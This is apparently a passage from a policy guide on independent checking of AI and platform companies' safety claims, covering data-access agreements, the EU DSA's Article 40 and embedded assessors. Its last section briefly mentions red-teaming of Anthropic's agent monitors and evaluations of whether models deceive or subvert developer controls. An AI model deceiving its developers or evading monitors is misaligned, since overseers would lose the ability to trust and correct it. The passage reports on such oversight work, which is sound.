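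For the log analysis, automated classifiers checked more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot, producing about 36 million classifications. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and received 4,076 survey responses. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

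Phang and colleagues published the classifiers' instructions, so anyone can run them on donated conversations and compare the labels with human judgements. But nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company selected the right users or counted their conversations correctly. For good privacy reasons, no person read the conversations in the log analysis and the study kept only the labels, so reviewers can't use its records to look for mislabelled conversations. The evidence that the labels were accurate comes from a small set of OpenAI's internal examples and from a correlation with the survey answers. An agreement could have provided for asking some survey respondents to let outside reviewers read a few of their conversations.

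The trial followed 981 people for 28 days. Its full account, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that an ethics board approved the experiment and that participants sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned them different versions of ChatGPT and different instructions for using it, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Another university could repeat the trial with its own volunteers without seeing OpenAI's logs, although an exact repeat would require the same versions of ChatGPT.

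In both studies, very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused this, because the researchers assigned people a version of ChatGPT, not a number of hours, and people who were already struggling may have chatted more. Random assignment also doesn't fully rule out bias in the finding that voice users had better well-being, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned version could have affected.

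### The clauses to negotiate

Almost every clause in an agreement can be worded so that it does or doesn't leave the company in control. The company also has a legitimate interest in each clause, and researchers will get further if they offer another way to protect that interest. The time limits in the table are suggestions.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version | Company's legitimate interest |
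|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | The company picks or approves every question | Researchers choose, and the company may refuse only in writing, for legal, privacy or practical reasons | Avoiding requests that expose users or take months of engineering |
| Data extraction | Employees who know the hypothesis send a finished file | Researchers write or audit the query and control the random sampling | Keeping outsiders' queries from disrupting live systems |
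| Running the code | The company runs the analysis and reports the results | Researchers run their own code on individual records in a secure environment | Stopping anyone from copying private conversations |
| Documentation | A list of variable names | Full definitions, classifier error rates and a log of product changes, which researchers may publish | Protecting ranking formulas and exact safety thresholds |
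| Pre-publication review | The company must approve the manuscript | The company has 30 days to comment and can remove only personal data and secrets listed in advance | Catching a privacy leak before it becomes permanent |
| Redaction and delay | The company can cut "confidential" material and delay publication indefinitely | Researchers mark every cut, a neutral person settles disputes, and total delay cannot exceed 60 days | Fixing a security flaw before attackers read about it |
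| Funding | The company pays in stages and can stop | An outside funder pays, or the company pays the university in full at the start | Capping its costs |
| Liability | Researchers cover any loss the company suffers | The university covers its own misuse of data up to a fixed sum, and the company promises not to sue over findings | Recovering its losses if a researcher leaks data |
| Sharing with reviewers | Only named team members may see the data | Journal reviewers and later researchers can get the same access | Limiting how many people see personal data |
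| Termination | The company can leave at any time and demand deletion of all results | The company can suspend access after a data breach, but researchers can still publish and an archive keeps the data | Stopping a leak at once |

### Questions, data and documentation

Meta could refuse a study design only on narrow grounds, but it still limited what the academics could study. Some wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation, and Meta did not allow it. A similar limit for a chatbot might let researchers compare two existing models but not design and test a better crisis response. If the company insists on such a limit, the researchers should be free to publish the ideas it refused.

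An agreement should also cover the order in which studies are done. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these papers were the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed to the order, which had a good practical basis because experiments are quicker to analyse. But many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for political division, while a broader study of the information on Facebook had to wait.

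Who controls data extraction matters because researchers can't analyse records they never receive. The academics could catch programming mistakes by reviewing Meta's code, but not necessarily a gap in the underlying tables. Facebook made this kind of error when it left about half of its American users out of data it shared through Social Science One.

For chatbot logs, researchers can easily prevent the company from hand-picking a sample. The company numbers every eligible conversation and deposits a sealed copy of the list with a third party. The researchers then choose a random number that determines the sample. The company can't predict this number, and any later change to the list could be detected by checking it against the sealed copy. This doesn't prove that the list is complete, so the researchers should also compare its length with the company's published usage figures.

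In the election studies, the academics often watched over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran an analysis. Where possible, the academics repeated it themselves on a Meta platform, using data without identifying details. Both are better than accepting a finished table. But researchers normally explore the data freely on their own computers, which is how they find problems nobody told them to look for.

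The documentation clause, more than any other, should require the company to disclose any dataset, product change or internal study that it knows could alter the result, even if nobody asks. One academic team asked Meta for data on who follows whom on Facebook, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

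### Review, redaction and delay

Meta could read the election papers before publication but could request changes only to protect confidential or personally identifiable information. It requested no changes to the paper on political ads. An agreement that grants even this limited right should define "confidential", because a company could otherwise apply the word to almost any unflattering internal figure. The two sides should list the protected items before the work begins, when neither knows which figures will be embarrassing.

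Delays are especially damaging to research on chatbots. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model several times in 2025, so a six-month delay could leave researchers describing a model that has been replaced. A short delay to fix a security flaw is reasonable, and it makes sense to limit delays in the same way in embedded assessors' contracts. But researchers who find a continuing danger to users should be free to warn a regulator immediately.

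The agreement should also specify who may announce the results and when. Meta wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. The project's original rules also kept the results from executives until a few weeks before publication, which gave them less time to apply pressure. Once the papers are out, the company is entitled to interpret them publicly, but the researchers must be free to contradict it publicly.

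### Funding and liability

Wagner argues that research of this kind should not depend entirely on the company for funding. The election team gained some independence by refusing Meta's money, but many scholars, especially outside rich universities, can't afford to work for years without support. Several team members also disclosed other ties, such as attending events where Meta paid for food, travel or lodging.

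Such ties are common, and researchers often don't disclose them. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) describes a study that found undisclosed ties in nearly a third of the research it examined. Industry-linked studies were also more likely to focus on particular topics. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains that companies have a reason to care about the topics because evidence of harm can lead to regulation that cuts their profits. If several companies paid into a fund that an outside board distributed, researchers could earn a salary without depending on the company they study.

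Liability terms get less attention than publication rights but can be just as effective at keeping findings from being published. A graduate student who has personally promised to cover a company's losses may drop a finding rather than risk a lawsuit. The university should therefore sign the agreement and accept liability for conversations its staff leak through carelessness, but not for a fall in the company's share price caused by an accurate paper. To reassure a company that fears lawsuits, the researchers can promise not to give the data to litigants voluntarily, as long as they remain free to obey a court order and to testify about what they have published.

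### Sharing the data and ending the agreement

Outsiders can apply to reanalyse the election data through the Social Media Archive, or SOMAR, at the University of Michigan. Allcott and colleagues write that the archive, not Meta, vets the applications, and that researchers may use the data to study elections or to validate the results. Applicants need an ethics review and a signed data-use agreement, according to SOMAR. ICPSR's *The Research Lifecycle at SOMAR* says that approval typically takes up to six weeks and that setting up the secure environment can take another ten working days.

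Since March 2026, the archive has charged new users of that environment $1,000 to start and $371 a month, according to SOMAR. The first year of access costs $5,452, which is little for a funded project but a lot for a journal reviewer, who normally works for free. An agreement that promises reviewers access should also set aside money for it.

A study can lose data even if nobody ends the contract. Allcott and colleagues had planned to keep removing political ads from users' feeds into December, but Meta unexpectedly stopped running political ads from Election Day. The team also discovered that the Instagram sample had been matched with the wrong ad information. By then, the project had cut the links between the research data and users' accounts to protect privacy, so the team could recover the correct information for only 13% of the Instagram participants. The error didn't affect the estimated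 effects of removing ads. An independent archive could keep such links sealed for a fixed period while other researchers check the work, then destroy them.

Bagchi and colleagues could question the election study because they had their own agreement with Meta for the dataset on news links. Meta neither oversaw nor reviewed their work. But they note that Facebook hasn't updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody can use it to check a later election the same way. Old findings can't substitute for a new check either, because later changes to a platform may invalidate them, as Tucker and Allen warn in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*.

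### When an intermediary decides on access

In medicine, a researcher who wants a company's trial data often applies to an intermediary. One such intermediary, the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, began with the device maker Medtronic. Two outside teams reanalysed the trial data for Medtronic's bone-growth product, rhBMP-2, and found that it had little or no advantage over a bone graft. Johnson & Johnson joined the project later. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing* describes how an independent steering committee of experts in research and ethics helped write the project's rules, with public comment.

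Johnson & Johnson's drug business has made the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project the independent panel for requests to use its trial data, according to *Amivantamab plus lazertinib in osimertinib-relapsed EGFR-mutant advanced non-small cell lung cancer*. Applicants must submit an analysis plan, and YODA doesn't support requests to use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes. Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* lists more than 500 trials available to request and 215 publications from 166 research projects.

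Vivli, a platform shared by many drug companies, works in a similar way. *Impact of finerenone on chronic kidney disease progression in Chinese patients* explains that Bayer has no part in the review panel's decisions. For Roche's trials, *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer* reports an average wait of a few months, followed by 365 days of free use in a secure environment. Vivli publishes a list matching each paper to its data request. One 2026 entry is a study led from Flinders University in Australia that pooled cancer trials from nine companies to compare survival and side effects in men and women. Negotiating nine separate contracts for that study would have been very slow.

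An intermediary makes it much harder for a company to favour friendly researchers or reject awkward questions. But Bayer still sets its own criteria for which clinical trials to list, and YODA keeps a list of trials that are unavailable. Panels that review requests for trial data also have the advantage that each trial has a written protocol and a known number of patients. Chatbot logs have neither, so an intermediary would need the power to audit how the company extracts the data as well as to approve requests.

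Intermediaries can also lose their role. ICPSR's *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026) reports that since December 8, 2025, researchers who want to use the Meta Content Library, which holds public posts from Meta's platforms, have had to apply through Meta's own portal. An agreement should prevent the company from taking back decisions about access while studies are under way.

### When to call a result independent

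A finding based on a company's data should not be called independent unless the agreement met all of these terms:

- The researchers chose the question and fixed the main analysis before seeing any results, and they could publish the company's reasons for refusing a request.
- Someone outside the company checked how it selected and extracted the records.
- The researchers, or another outside party, ran the analysis on individual records.
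- The company disclosed its definitions and all relevant product changes, and the researchers could publish them.
- The company could not block the paper, change its conclusions or delay it beyond a fixed date.
- Neither payment nor continued access depended on the results.
- Another team can get the same data to check the work.

Wagner's stricter standard would also rule out studies that rely wholly on company funding. A company that pays in full at the start loses most of its power to punish a bad result, though researchers may still hope for another grant from it.

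The election studies met the terms on publication and reanalysis but fell short on control of the raw data, and the papers left out the changes to the feed. "Academic-led research with Meta" describes them better than "independent research". OpenAI's log analysis was company research with university co-authors. Even Bagchi and colleagues, who worked without any oversight from Meta, relied on a dataset that the company had prepared, and their analysis did not independently check that the data were complete.

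## Using the legal right of access in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services in the EU to give researchers data for studying serious risks to the European public. These services can't simply refuse a valid request, whereas a company can decline to sign a data-access agreement. For non-public data, a regulator decides which researchers qualify and what they receive. ChatGPT comes under the same duty around the start of 2027. As of mid-September 2026, no researcher was known to have obtained non-public data through Article 40.

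The duty covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nearly half of the companies on the list are not American (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A smaller chatbot company has no duty under Article 40, even if it makes safety claims.

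### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that people can already see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers at universities and non-profit groups can apply directly to the company. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what the research needs. Article 40(12) also protects researchers who scrape (automatically collect) public data, according to Commission slides published by EU DisinfoLab (2025).

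Access to public data depends heavily on the company. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) describes continuing disputes over which data count as public. In another conference report, Bruns writes that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. These shares are rough because some of the evidence on outcomes comes from researchers' own reports. Some application forms also demand information that Article 40 doesn't require.

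Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as conversation logs, moderation records and internal experiments. Anyone checking a claim based on deployment data will nearly always need it. Applicants must meet the conditions above, belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. Their project must study a "systemic risk" in the EU or a measure meant to reduce one. A national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator, checks these requirements and grants vetted researcher status for one project.

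The systemic risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, harm to minors and serious harm to mental well-being. Testing a company's claim that a chatbot safeguard works is clearly within the research purposes Article 40 allows, because it assesses a measure against one of those risks.

### From application to delivery

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since October 29, 2025, sets out the procedure for accessing non-public data. The table lists the regulation's time limits along with the DSA's own limits for the company's objection and the reply to it.

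| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Application through the online DSA data access portal | Researcher | None |
| Decision on whether to demand the data | Coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Request to change the demand | Company | 15 days |
| Decision on that request | Same coordinator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
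| Agreement on a mediator | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Company and coordinator, and the researcher if invited | At most 40 working days |
| Access to the data | Company | The date that the coordinator set |

If every stage takes the full time, the procedure lasts about 33 weeks, not counting holidays, extensions or court cases.

Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the company has its EU base. For most of the biggest services, the latter is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If researchers apply at home instead, their coordinator gives only an initial opinion, and the Irish regulator makes the decision. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* still encourages EU researchers to apply at home because the regulator expects many applications. The regulator reads documents only in English or Irish,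 and it tells applicants to check first whether public data would be enough.

Coordinators ask for documents for each condition. The Dutch coordinator, ACM, accepts a declaration signed by the research organisation as proof of affiliation. It warns that a commercial interest can be indirect, such as a family connection or friendship with a senior employee of the company. Applicants must give the source, amount and duration of their funding, and explain why they need each kind of data, what could go wrong with it and how they will protect it. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission, 2009) lets Coimisiún na Meán demand further information in writing before it decides.

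If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand that specifies the data, the dates and the conditions of access. It also publishes an overview on the portal, so another team can see what it approved and ask for the same data.

The company can object only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. In either case, it must propose an alternative. Under the regulation's preamble, commercial considerations may justify a more secure form of access but not an automatic refusal. The company pays for any mediation, which cannot bind the coordinator. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands, although the company can still go to court.

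The rules on delivery give researchers rights they would otherwise have to negotiate. The company must supply codebooks, change logs and other documents needed to understand the data. It cannot forbid standard analytical tools or impose its own deletion rules unless the reasoned request includes them. If such rules had governed the 2020 election studies, the academics would have had a strong claim to a log of Meta's changes to the news feed.

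The company keeps some of its power. Coordinators can take proposed non-disclosure agreements into account when they set the conditions, so the company may again bargain hard over confidentiality. The company also still extracts the data, and the procedure includes no routine outside check that the extract is complete. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, researchers also face continuing checks and can lose access at any time.

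### The refused request for TikTok data

*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, gives the most detailed account of an Article 40(4) application. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know how paid influencers and political live streams on TikTok might have amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools failed to deliver, and for non-public data such as reported content, reshares outside the app and internal enforcement guidelines.

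They applied through the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. On February 19, 2026, Coimisiún na Meán refused, finding that the application fell short on five of the seven criteria. The team had not:

- proved that its members were affiliated to a research organisation
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests
- shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements
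- justified the data and the time frames
- explained what they could publish without exposing personal data

By elimination, the regulator seems to have accepted the applicants' funding disclosure and the link to a systemic risk. This is mildly encouraging for safety researchers, since most of the failures concerned evidence about the applicants rather than the value of the research question. For example, both applicants worked full time at their universities, but they had sent proof in a language that the Irish authority doesn't accept. The objection to the data and time frames is more serious, because another certificate wouldn't resolve it.

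Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure, not a grant proposal. A company can challenge the resulting decision in court, so the coordinator needs a file that would survive the challenge. Irish law governed their whole case, and the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, although they had assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply because they filed in the Netherlands.

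They also advise researchers to treat the application as their university's rather than their own. Researchers need to involve lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. Few researchers know all of these staff, most of whom are unfamiliar with Article 40. Two universities working on the same project also need a contract that settles who is liable if data leak.

The team regrets applying so early, before the Dutch and Irish authorities had published much guidance. Later applicants can avoid some of the team's mistakes, so this refusal is weak evidence about their chances. But two team members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, which suggests that knowing the law in general isn't enough.

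Their last concern is about what happens after a team gets access. If only the approved team may see the data, journal reviewers can't check the analysis. Some results may also be too sensitive for an ordinary paper. A second team could copy the published request and apply, but it might wait most of a year.

### Whether any request has succeeded

Two articles from September 2026 disagree about whether any researchers have received vetted access under Article 40(4). On September 4, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted-researcher access to investigate Google. On September 16, Bruns reported from a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS that coordinators had approved no Article 40(4) applications.

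AlgorithmWatch's own account supports Bruns. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a data request but no approval. The group suspects that the AI summaries above Google's search results are costing news sites readers. In the week the new rules took effect, it asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary. It filed the request with the German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur. An AlgorithmWatch press release explains that the group had already complained there about the summaries. Google's EU base is in Ireland, so the German authority could only give an opinion.

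In May 2026, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). If the coordinator did approve AlgorithmWatch's request, it must have done so the following summer, and Weller must have missed it. More probably, Vermeulen and Lemoine described a pending request as if it had been approved.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) gives the latest official count, 49 applications by May 19, 2026. Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects including illegal content, advertising and AI features. The 80-working-day limit had run out for all 49 by about September 10. If there were still no approvals a week later, the coordinators must have refused the applications, extended the deadline or sent them back for more work.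 Bruns writes that coordinators go through several rounds with researchers before they consider approval.

Researchers had planned to submit far more requests than they did. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) drew 116 responses, and 103 of those researchers expected to submit a total of 602 requests in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and whats next*. Spread evenly over the year, that would have been about 330 requests by May 19, nearly seven times the actual number. People usually do less than they plan, and some researchers are probably waiting for a first request to succeed. The shortfall meant a much shorter queue for the Irish authority, which was then responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services.

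The delay began before the portal opened. AlgorithmWatch says the right of access should have taken effect on February 17, 2024. It filed a request that day about chatbots and the coming European elections, then waited 20 months for the rules that would let a coordinator process such requests.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

National coordinators assess the applications, but the Commission enforces Article 40 against the companies. Its Article 40 cases so far concern public data. On December 5, 2025, it issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for three breaches. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users and that its archive of advertisements was inadequate. On researcher access, it found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping public data and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

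In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The approval shows that the Commission found X's promises adequate, but a clear fall in X's rejection rate would be better evidence that researchers are getting the data.

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides. When the Commission summarised its enforcement of researcher access in May 2026, it cited the fine on X and binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, but no final decision against Meta or TikTok.

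This remedy is slow. In X's case, the Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2024 and approved the compliance plan two years later. At that pace, Meta and TikTok would have approved plans in October 2027. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says the Commission looks for patterns of refusals and doesn't rule on individual ones. Researchers should still report refusals, because the reports can help establish a pattern, but they shouldn't design a study that depends on getting a refusal overturned.

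### The dispute over what counts as data

The DSA gives researchers a right to data without defining "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined the rules, the companies' published data catalogues and ten submissions from a 2024 consultation, which covered 15 of the 25 services then designated. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only quantitative raw datasets. X objected to giving out raw data. Meta said companies shouldn't have to create new data, for example by building new logging systems.

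The delegated regulation's preamble supports a broad reading of the right of access. Its examples of data include records of what individual users saw, the results of A/B tests (experiments that show different versions to different users), and logs of changes to moderation systems. The list is useful for testing safety claims because companies rarely publish their experiments or classifier changes. But a company could still contest an item on it, because a preamble guides the interpretation of a law and creates no duty by itself.

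Meta's objection has some merit. A right to existing records is different from a right to make a company's engineers do new studies, and according to the preamble, a company may lack access to data because they don't exist. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by requesting the records they need to calculate the answer themselves. For example, if a company has never calculated how often its classifier misses suicidal users, a request for that error rate may fail, but researchers could estimate it by requesting a random sample of conversations with the classifier's scores.

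Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly linked to datasets and tools they already offered, while the fashion retailer Zalando listed A/B tests and moderation documents. In Bruns's report, Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may request data that the catalogues leave out, but they have to guess what the company stores. Old system cards, court exhibits and former employees' testimony can help them guess accurately.

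### What ChatGPT's designation covers

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because its search function had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months to comply, "by January 2027", but no exact date. Under the DSA, the four months start when the Commission notifies the company, so if OpenAI received the notice on August 31, its duties begin at the very end of December.

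It isn't settled whether those duties cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because people can chat with it without searching the web. The designation doesn't appear to separate chat from search. The Commission has treated other mixed services narrowly. For example, it designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages.

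Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including chat anyway. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. The argument seems reasonable, since the same model writes the answers whether or not it has searched the web, and one conversation can contain both kinds of answer. The Commission also expects designated services to assess effects on minors and mental well-being, and it would be strange for ChatGPT's assessment to leave out the conversations in which people describe their distress. But OpenAI could point to Snapchat, and no regulator or court has settled the question.

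Reading Article 40 to cover only searches would badly weaken it as a way to test safety claims. OpenAI's figures on suicidal users cover all its traffic, and someone in crisis who wants to talk may never trigger a search. Search data could reveal a failure in those searches without showing whether the overall figures were right.

Researchers will probably learn much less about ChatGPT than about social media through Article 40(12), because most of ChatGPT's content is private. Whether the answers to researchers' own automated prompts count as publicly accessible data is also an open question. If they do, the provision would protect people who run test accounts from some of the legal threats they now face under platforms' terms of service.

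### A sample request on self-harm safeguards

Suppose OpenAI repeats its October 2025 claim of a 65% cut in non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm, this time for an update in 2027. Choosing an update from after OpenAI's DSA duties begin avoids an argument over whether the law covers older data. OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on a request for the data behind the claim.

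| Part of the request | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Topic | Whether ChatGPT's update of [date] reduced the share of non-compliant replies to people in the EU who express suicidal intent |
| Systemic risk | Serious harm to mental well-being, and harm to minors. The project also assesses whether the update works as a measure against these risks |
| Totals | For each of the eight weeks before and after the update, the number of EU users, conversations, conversations flagged for self-harm and conversations that displayed a crisis resource. Separate totals for adults and minors, and for conversations with and without web search |
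| Documents | Definitions and grader instructions, known error rates, and a dated log of changes to the model, the classifier and related safeguards |
| Experiments | The design and results of every randomised test of a self-harm safeguard on EU users in those 16 weeks, including tests that OpenAI stopped early |
| Conversations | From each eight-week period, 700 random conversations that the classifier flagged and 300 that scored just below its threshold, with the scores. No more than one per user, and no names or contact details |
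| Analysis | Clinicians who don't know the date or model version judge which users expressed suicidal intent and which replies met OpenAI's standard |
| Security | Researchers read conversations only in a secure processing environment, a controlled system from which they can't remove the data. They export no total that covers fewer than ten people |
| Data protection | Public-interest research under Articles 6(1)(e) and 9(2)(j) of the GDPR, with a full impact assessment attached |
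| Applicants | Signed proof of affiliation and independence for every researcher, and the source, amount and dates of all funding, in English |
| Publication | A free paper with the totals, definitions and code, and no quotations from users |
| Duration | Twelve months from the first day of access |

The numbers in the request need a justification, since the TikTok team failed on this point. If a third of the flags are correct, 700 flagged conversations contain about 233 real cases. That is enough to detect a 65% reduction in bad replies if about 10% of replies were bad before the update. The estimate would be imprecise, with a margin of error from about 24% to about 84%. But if the update had changed nothing, the same sample would normally rule out a reduction as large as 65%.

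Showing that the reduction was at least half would take about 2,250 real cases from each period, or nearly 7,000 flagged conversations. A coordinator might find a request for so many intimate conversations disproportionate, so an applicant could sensibly start with the smaller sample and ask for more if the result is promising but unclear.

Because the request asks for separate totals for conversations with and without web search, the part about searches can go ahead even if OpenAI persuades the coordinator that ordinary chat falls outside the designation. The sample of conversations should also show which ones used web search.

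OpenAI might also have changed its classifier during the 16 weeks. Scoring all the conversations again with one version could count as creating new data, so the researchers could offer to run the classifier themselves in the secure environment. If OpenAI objects that revealing the exact threshold would help people evade its safeguards, the researchers could accept scores on an altered scale that preserves their order.

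The randomised tests are the most valuable item because they would be stronger evidence than any before-and-after comparison. If OpenAI answers that it ran none, that would also be useful, because it would mean the company lacks the best evidence for its claim.

Some records will disappear before anyone can study them. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats and Temporary Chats within 30 days, and just deciding on an access request can take 80 working days. People may be especially likely to delete conversations about suicide, so the paper would have to limit its conclusions to the conversations that users kept.

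### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government make regulations that would require online services to give researchers information about online safety, but this right of access doesn't exist yet. An expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou, who worked on the taskforce's research, gives a practical reason to hurry. The British government expects Meta to extend the time limits and late-night restrictions from its American settlement to teenagers in the UK, and someone independent will need data to find out whether they work.

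In the United States, senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would have required platforms to supply data for research proposals approved by the National Science Foundation.

Researchers in both countries can use the European law in the meantime. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains that Article 40 requires the research to concern risks in the EU but lets the researchers live anywhere. A team in Texas could therefore study how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users in France, though the findings might not hold for users in Texas. The team would also need extra legal safeguards if personal data left the EU.

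## Relying on auditors and assessors with inside access

A vetted researcher under Article 40 sees only the records in the approved request. Someone with inside access can much more easily find out whether the company ran other experiments, left out a product or changed a classifier halfway through. Few academics will get that access, so on these questions they have to rely on someone who has it, such as an auditor, who checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, or an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

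People with inside access can find problems that outside testers would miss. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, was seeking an embedded role, so it had an interest in making this argument. But the argument also applies to safeguards for users. Outside testers can use test accounts to see how ChatGPT replies to a suicidal teenager, but not to see what OpenAI's staff do with the resulting alert.

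### The proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced ("frontier") AI developers. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. A full audit of OpenAI would therefore include its claims about users in crisis.

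Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors who see only public information can't tell under what conditions a company ran a test, whether the result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit can rule out.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
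| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information includes the internal workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors would need more of this information at higher levels. To check a claim about deployment data, they would also need conversation logs and the classifier's error rates.

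Only AAL-4 rules out serious deception, and it is not yet feasible, so any audit done today assumes some honesty on the company's part. An academic who cites such an audit should state that assumption. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. If an auditor approved the error rates of a suicide classifier in March and the company moved the threshold in April, the approval would no longer apply.

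Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, helped write the proposal. Ten months later, OpenAI chose all three organisations as embedded assessors. The employees' expertise is a good reason to take the proposal seriously, but their organisations also benefit if companies adopt it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive it. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news story *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal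 tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
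| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts from training and testing |
| Company's power over the report | Can redact non-public information but not veto publication | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information, and bars results on models used only internally |
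| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depend on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

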